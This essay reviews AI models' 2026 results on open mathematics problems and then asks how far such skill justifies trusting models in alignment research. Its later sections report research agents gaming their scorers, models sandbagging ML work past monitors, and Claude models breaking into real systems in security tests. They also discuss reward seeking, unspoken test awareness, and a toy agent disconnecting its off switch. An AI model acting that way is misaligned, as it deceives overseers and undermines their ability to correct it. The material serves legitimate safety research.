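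Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, in a more general form. The formal version is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to distil the proof's ideas. Until they do, it will be hard to tell how much of it reuses known methods.

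An earlier case comes from geometry. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs if they are the corners of a square with sides one unit long, and five if they form two equilateral triangles of that side length that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n, no arrangement does much better than a suitably scaled square grid. An unreleased model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

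In *How AI solved an open math problem*, Hulick reports two mathematicians' different views of what models are good at. Sébastien Bubeck, who works for OpenAI, said that the model had applied sophisticated tools from its vast knowledge of mathematics, and that such models combine existing things very well. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said that AI is most useful for exploring "a thousand dead ends" to find the occasional connection that people have missed.

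Most of Gick and Holyoak's unprompted students failed because they didn't notice that a story they remembered applied to the problem. Bloom's description suggests a way around this difficulty. A solver that tries every method it knows doesn't have to notice which one fits, as long as it can tell when an attempt has failed. It would succeed at far transfer by persistence, and might still do badly with only one attempt.

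### Two formulas that differ only in their signs

For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger square tables, both use every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

The determinant and the permanent look similar, but the determinant is much easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can first turn most of the numbers in the table into zeros. For a table with 100 rows, this takes a few hundred thousand multiplications. The permanent has no such property, and the best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a table of the same size. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method can compute the permanent of every table with n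 rows using at most nᵏ additions and multiplications, for any fixed k. Specialists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's shows that, for some constant c, the permanent requires at least

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations. Since nᵏ = exp(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, no fixed k is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

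In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that both proofs seem to rely on a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in 1891 to show that no list can contain every endless string of 0s and 1s. Given any list of such strings, he constructed a new string that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. Computer scientists have long used the same idea to construct a problem that no program of a given kind can solve. Such problems are usually artificial, whereas nobody designed the permanent to be hard. The compression step presumably connects the constructed problem to the permanent.

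This transfer is less distant than Sauer's trick, because diagonalisation was already a standard tool in the field. It is more striking that the models did not use Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley aimed at a closely related question. A model that chose methods by how often they appear alongside a problem would probably have started there, though these models may have done so and given up.

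The proofs also account for the small difference between the two formulas. They exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where adding and subtracting are the same operation and the permanent equals the determinant. An argument that ignored the signs would have wrongly implied that the determinant is hard to compute. Aaronson based his account on a first reading, a day after the release, so it may need revision as specialists study the compression step.

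### A record built on a surface from 2006

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows reuse but hardly any transfer. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One rational solution (where x and y are whole numbers or fractions) is x = 3 and y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29 and y = 0.383, another rational solution, and repeating this kind of step gives infinitely many. A curve's rank is the number of independent rational solutions needed to generate all the others, with at most finitely many exceptions, and this curve has rank 1.

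Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians compete to find curves of higher rank. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the record in days. By November, the record was 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page in Andrej Dujella's collection of records, lists 32 independent solutions for one such curve, so anyone can check them by computer.

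All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He found a surface that yields elliptic curves with high ranks when sliced in the right way, and searchers look for the best slices. Elkies designed the technique for this purpose, so the models didn't have to adapt it to a new problem. "AI is now a real participant in the search," Dujella told the magazine, but a person constructed the surface that makes the records possible. People also extended the method. Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist, has found several other productive surfaces since August.

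Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, a co-discoverer of one of the rank-32 curves, thinks progress on this question requires a new idea. Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half-expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. That didn't happen, and Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has such a method. Their view covers only one problem, but it contrasts with the October release, since models improved on the record here without changing how people think about ranks.

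### Methods that experts did not recognise

Other proofs seem more original. The October release included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard technique does. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years.

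Proofs in this area often use a redundant code to represent a candidate solution, so that a test can catch errors by reading only a few positions. Specialists have several such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code", but the model used neither of these. Moshkovitz described the model's code as completely new, bizarre and recursive, and suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist. If the code is new, as she says, the model followed a familiar general plan but devised the central component itself.

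She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. It names many earlier results without explaining why they apply despite known impossibility results. Its citations are often irrelevant, so readers can't tell from the references which methods the model borrowed.

Another problem in the release had an obvious method that didn't work. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Nobody knew whether the same holds for solutions in fractions. The two questions are different, since 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

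The natural way to extend the old result to fractions is to find an extra equation that has a solution in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. Adding this equation for each unknown would turn any whole-number problem into a problem about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, where no algorithm can exist. But nobody could find such an equation. Leech and colleagues report that the model's 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for fractions doesn't need one, and that it builds on two other new results from the same release.

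Models that failed MATH-Perturb's hard problems sometimes kept using a familiar method that no longer worked. This model evidently didn't, but the method it used instead could come from elsewhere in mathematics. So could the approach behind the release's algorithm for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, even though Aaronson describes it as completely different from the one behind the previous record of about n^2.37.

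### What people contributed

If a mathematician suggests the method, the model gets credit for a connection it didn't make. The clearest statement on this point concerns minimum spanning trees, where the task is to find the cheapest way to connect all the towns on a map, given the cost of laying cable between each pair. The best earlier algorithm that made no random choices had a running time that grew very slightly faster than the size of the map. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one whose running time is proportional to the size of the map, ending a search of several decades.

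The three researchers wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", in a passage Aaronson quotes. The model was OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers verified its argument, then simplified and clarified it. Their account makes it unlikely that an expert's hint explains the result, but we can't tell from it whether the model borrowed the main ideas.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI produced most of the October results by giving one prompt to one AI agent. That leaves little room for people to steer the agent as it works. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of how the model reached them. For the others, outsiders can't check whether the prompt contained a hint or how many methods the model tried before one worked.

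People had more to do once the problems were solved. Staff used the same model to help prepare the manuscripts for ten results that OpenAI announced in August, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Many leading mathematicians think this later work matters most. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao posted on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They accept that models can solve major problems in many fields. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and they object that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

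Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the standards for understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs that no individual can fully absorb, such as the thousands of pages that classify the finite simple groups. He argues that a community of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs the same way.

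The dispute is mainly about what mathematics is for, but the medallists' complaint also affects the evidence on transfer. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid without identifying where its ideas came from. Tracing them takes someone who knows the neighbouring fields, as Sauer did. The known cases of borrowing are therefore those that such a person happened to read, and there are probably many more.

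### How many problems did the models fail to solve?

The October release is unusual because OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model had tried as well as its successes, so a success rate can be calculated. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9.3%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% had a complete proof in Lean by 10 October.

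| What counts as a success | Number (approximate) | Share of 4,000 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3 |
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9 |
| Complete proof in Lean | 156 | 3.9 |

OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others within four days, but this hardly affects these shares. The choice of problems affects them far more. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the ten August results came from around 500 attempted problems, which would be a rate of 2%. The rumour has no named source, and different models may have made the attempts. Still, rates that range from 2% to 45% are little help in predicting how a model would do on a problem that someone else picked.

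The amount of searching also matters. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 64%. Hao and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each Putnam problem. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used as much, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours for every problem with a published result. The proof about the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more. In the search for elliptic curves, Li estimates that he and others have gone through about 10¹⁹ curves, and they have found three of rank 32 or more.

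A model can therefore score poorly on disguised problems and still prove a famous conjecture. The models tested also differ. Most of the benchmark results come from models that were public in 2025 or early 2026, and an unreleased model from autumn 2026 may be much better even on its first attempt.

The 9.3% figure also isn't a rate of transfer. Some of the 372 solutions may rest on new ideas, and 78 of the solutions are counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through cases. The failures are even harder to interpret, because a model may have missed a method that would have worked, or there may be no such method yet. To measure transfer, researchers would need open problems that someone has already solved with a method from another field but kept secret.

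First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, comes close to this design. Experts had already solved all ten, at least two of which had been open for years, so they can check whether a model found the same method they did. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems and published its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026), so its failures can be counted. But ten problems are too few for a precise rate. A model that solved five could have a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. A larger set, with each problem labelled by the field its method came from, would show how often models make such connections and how much that depends on the number of attempts.

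## How far do these findings justify trusting model reasoning in alignment research?

Alignment researchers may ask a model to prove a theorem about an idealised agent, run an experiment on another model and interpret the results, or judge from a set of experiments whether a new model is safe to release. Software can check the proof and a benchmark can score many experiments, but researchers have no agreed way to check the judgement.

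### AI agents as alignment researchers

Two detailed studies of models doing such work gave them experiments with a numerical score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the researcher has to train a stronger model from those labels. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered,

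PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where student and teacher are the accuracies of the strong and the weak model. The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels.

The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

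That figure probably overstates the agents' ability. They could submit as many predictions as they liked to the program that scored them, so the test data helped them choose their methods. Some of them cheated outright. An agent could submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and if the score rose, the new answer was correct. Agents also trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best by luck, and on coding tasks they ran programs they were supposed to judge without running. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

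The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks and models. When the researchers moved two of them from chat to mathematics and code, the best one worked on both, but the other failed on code. That method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they drew out the model's preferences poorly.

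In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later guarded against much of this. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), from open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters by training them. The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each behaviour without seeing the test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The top method improved the hidden score for all ten behaviours. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

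For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea every time. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most cases, an agent had re-run the same method hoping for a lucky score. The monitor that looked for cheating was itself a Claude model, so the true rate could be higher.

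In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

### The argument from mathematical skill

These studies show that models can do useful alignment research when a score guides them. Someone might want to go further and trust their reasoning in general, because they solve such hard mathematics. That inference needs five premises:

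1. Models solve mathematical problems that had defeated experts.
2. The skills behind those solutions transfer to alignment research.
3. A model notices when a familiar method does not apply.
4. If the model makes a mistake anyway, a person or a program will catch it.
5. The model honestly reports what it has worked out.

The proofs of 2026 establish that models can solve such problems. It is less certain whether the skills transfer. OpenAI's model used a trick from ergodic theory in two distant problems, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a smaller model's scores in science and programming. Both results are encouraging, but every task had a correct answer that someone could recognise. A judgement about whether a model is safe differs from a theorem in its subject, its purpose and what counts as success. The findings make transfer plausible for proofs and scored experiments,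 but they provide very little evidence either way about safety judgements.

Chen and colleagues' study gives limited evidence about whether models notice that a method is unsuitable. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach they took from an earlier paper. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the agents started with supervised fine-tuning but switched to another kind of training once it scored higher. They didn't have to recognise in advance that the familiar method was inferior, because they could compare the scores.

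Mathematics also gives a solver the advantage of reliable checking. Suppose a model picks a sound approach 20% of the time. In 20 independent attempts, it has about a 99% chance of producing at least one sound argument, which a reliable checker can then identify. Without a checker, a reader who can't tell the 20 arguments apart has a 20% chance of choosing a sound one. A record of solved problems therefore reflects the quality of the checking as well as the model's reasoning. On a question without a checker, the near-miss errors that models made on altered competition problems would be much harder to filter out.

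### Would anyone see the mistakes?

Optimists reply that checking research is easier than producing it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to propose them. They also argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with questions whose answers can't be scored, presumably because people's unreliable judgements resemble a weak model's labels. If strong models also transfer well between problems, a person could supervise a lot of research by reviewing it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers automating this research an especially important use of AI labour, but warns that it can fail in several ways.

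Checking may not stay easy. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify. Something similar has already happened in mathematics, where a specialist found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture almost unreadable without AI help.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the sceptics' case. Automated alignment research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Producing that estimate involves several of what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents could make undetected mistakes in individual studies, or combine sound studies badly.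 Developers might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe, even if no agent had tried to sabotage the research.

Combining studies is risky because their mistakes may not be independent. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, 1% of dangerous models get past both tests. If both tests miss the same models, 10% get past both, and the second test adds nothing. An agent that assumed independence would then understate the risk tenfold, even if it made no error in either test.

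Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to produce work that people approve of would not solve this, because approval on a fuzzy task does not indicate correctness. In their view, developers can instead either break the task into parts that people can judge, or train agents on tasks with known answers and rely on them to generalise. The second option requires predicting how well agents will do on tasks where nobody can measure their performance. The reworded benchmarks are a poor basis for that prediction. The strongest models' performance fell little when only the wording changed, but GPT-5's fell far more when a scenario also hid some of the conditions.

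For some questions, a clear test exists but is too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls these tasks "unsafe to verify". For example, nobody should test whether a model would seize control of a company's computers by giving it a real opportunity to do so. Research on making models more capable raises fewer such questions, so it may be easier to automate.

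Even scored experiments can miss a problem. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's general abilities. All ten methods they reported lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but all ten passed because the check rejects only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't, even though some of the methods share a starting model.

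The checkers may also share the agents' mistakes. In the same study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and ran and graded the behavioural audits. Rule-based benchmarks and the hidden data provided some independent checks. On a fuzzy question where neither is available, a second Claude model may miss a mistake for the same reason the first one made it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

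A proof checker such as Lean almost completely rules out invalid steps in a proof. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the stated definitions and axioms, no matter how persuasive or unreadable the argument is. People still have to check that the proof adds no axiom that assumes the conclusion, that the formal statement matches the accompanying prose, and that its assumptions hold for real systems.

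Consider a small theorem about an agent with an off switch. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected value.

| Situation | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody presses the switch and the agent keeps running | 10 |
| Someone presses the switch and the agent shuts down | 5 |
| Someone presses the switch and the agent ignores it | 4 |

The theorem is that the agent shuts down whenever someone presses a working switch. The proof is that 5 is greater than 4, and Lean would accept it. A paper might then summarise the result as "the agent accepts shutdown".

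Now suppose the agent can disconnect the switch beforehand, at a cost of 1, and there is a 40% chance that someone will press it. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If it disconnects the switch, it keeps running whatever happens and gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disconnects the switch. The theorem is still true because it covers only working switches, but the summary is false.

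If people press the switch with probability q and disconnecting it costs c, the agent gains nothing by disconnecting it when

q × (10 − 5) ≤ c.

The prose claim needs this condition, or a guarantee that the agent can't touch the switch. The formal statement includes neither, because it starts when someone presses the switch. Lean can't detect the omission because the proof is valid.

Models make this kind of mistake, as they did when translating theorems into a more general field. Asking them for every hypothesis helped there, so it would be a sensible precaution in alignment research too. A stronger precaution is for a person to write the formal version of the claim that matters, such as "if people want the agent off, it turns off", before a model tries to prove it.

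Even a complete theorem would be about an idealised agent. A trained network may not maximise expected value, and no proof about the table above can show that it does. Researchers would need experiments to show that, and the experiments raise the difficulties described earlier.

### Could internal measurements give a warning?

If a model's internal activity showed when it was likely to be wrong, researchers could distrust an answer without knowing the right one. Circuit loading, which measures how much a model uses its usual arithmetic neurons, predicted failure on sums written in words better than it predicted success. But to find those neurons, de Varda and colleagues needed a format in which the model was nearly always right, and no such format exists for judgements about whether a model is safe. They also have no theory of why the measure works or when to expect it to fail, and their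 method identifies the neurons two formats share but not what those neurons compute.

Other tools translate a model's activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in a short text and another to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Leaving out important information makes the vector harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions but doesn't directly reward accuracy. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

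A tool like this might show that a model was uncertain about an argument it stated confidently. It is less likely to help with the off switch, because there is no uncertainty to detect if the model never considered whether the agent could disconnect the switch.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Tools that put internal activity into words already support monitors that Anthropic uses on its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Tools that cannot be trusted to catch misbehaviour unaided can hardly certify that a piece of reasoning is sound.

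Reading what models write is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A reviewer who checks only the written steps may miss a mistake in the unwritten ones.

### A capable model may not be an honest one

All the evidence on transfer concerns what models can do. A model could understand that a safety argument fails and still present it as sound. A model that is good at finding arguments can also find them for a conclusion it has a reason to prefer. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that models could deliberately do poor work in machine-learning research without a simple AI monitor noticing, though this did not show that they tend to do so. However, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, the company named "motivated reasoning"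 as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

Training could make this worse by rewarding models for satisfying their graders. A model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A model doing alignment research that had learned to satisfy its grader would behave well as long as the grader was right, but would fail on the fuzzy questions the grader got wrong.

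To test for reward seeking, researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, including their training, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward seeking.

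How could such a habit spread if nobody intends it? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, for an average of 51%. If training makes each attempt more common in proportion to its success, then

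change in share = Cov(habit, success) / average success = 0.009 / 0.51 ≈ 0.018.

The covariance is 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.51) = 0.009. The share rises from 10% to about 11.8% in one round and, if the success rates stay the same, reaches 81% after 20 rounds. The habit can spread without causing success, as long as it is correlated with it. A habit that never occurs can't spread, even if it would have succeeded often.

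Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework that describes mathematically how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward seeking.

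Training on more varied environments may favor strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one. If 1,000 training steps cover 10 environments equally, a trick that works in only one of them benefits from 100 steps. With 100 environments, it benefits from 10. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards (reward seeking), benefits from all 1,000 steps in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, reached a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety made reward seeking dominant even when it was very rare at first.

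Varied training is also a natural way to teach methods that transfer. A general mathematical method and a habit of pleasing the grader both work across environments, so the same training could strengthen both. Better transfer would then not be evidence of honesty. Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several training pipelines, but a framework can describe past changes accurately without reliably predicting how a new model will behave. The amount of reward seeking that training produces must also depend on how often the habit is rewarded, which developers can reduce by fixing graders that models can fool.

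### Equivalent questions and near-misses

Researchers who don't know the answer to a question can still test a model's reasoning about it by posing the question in several equivalent forms. The off-switch problem, for example, has the same structure as a problem about a contractor. The contractor earns $10,000 for finishing a job, $5,000 for stopping if the client cancels, and $4,000 for carrying on after a cancellation. There is a 40% chance that the client will want to cancel, and the contractor can pay $1,000 to become unreachable and finish the job. Staying reachable is worth $8,000 on average and becoming unreachable $9,000, so the contractor becomes unreachable. If a model predicts that the contractor will become unreachable but that the agent will leave its off switch alone, the story has affected the model's answer.

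Consistent answers are not enough, because a model could give the same stock reply to every version. Near-misses, which barely change the wording but change the correct answer, help to rule this out. For example, if disconnecting the switch costs 3 instead of 1, the agent gets 7 from disconnecting it and 8 from leaving it alone, so it leaves the switch alone. A model that has found the relevant condition will give the same answer for the switch and the contractor, but different answers for the two costs.

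Rewording a question removes only the mistakes that depend on its wording. Suppose that 5% of yes/no questions contain a trap that makes a model wrong on every version, and that for the other questions, each version has an independent 20% chance of a wrong answer. The model is then wrong 24% of the time on a single version. A majority vote is wrong 15% of the time with three versions and 7% with nine, but adding more versions never brings the figure below 5%. Asking models from different companies may remove some of the remaining mistakes, though probably not all, since the models learn from much of the same text.

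Someone also has to check that the versions are equivalent. Machine-written variants of test problems often changed the question by accident, and an alignment question without a formal statement is even easier to distort. If the model's answers differ between versions, a person should therefore look for the cause before concluding that the model reasoned badly.

Researchers can estimate how often a model goes wrong by mixing questions with known answers in with the real ones, including near-misses and safety arguments with a condition deliberately removed. They should test any model that reviews the work in the same way, since a reviewer that approves the flawed arguments offers little protection. They can test methods that agents discover on a dataset and a larger model that the agents have never seen. The test questions need to look like the real ones, because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes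 recognised a test without saying so.
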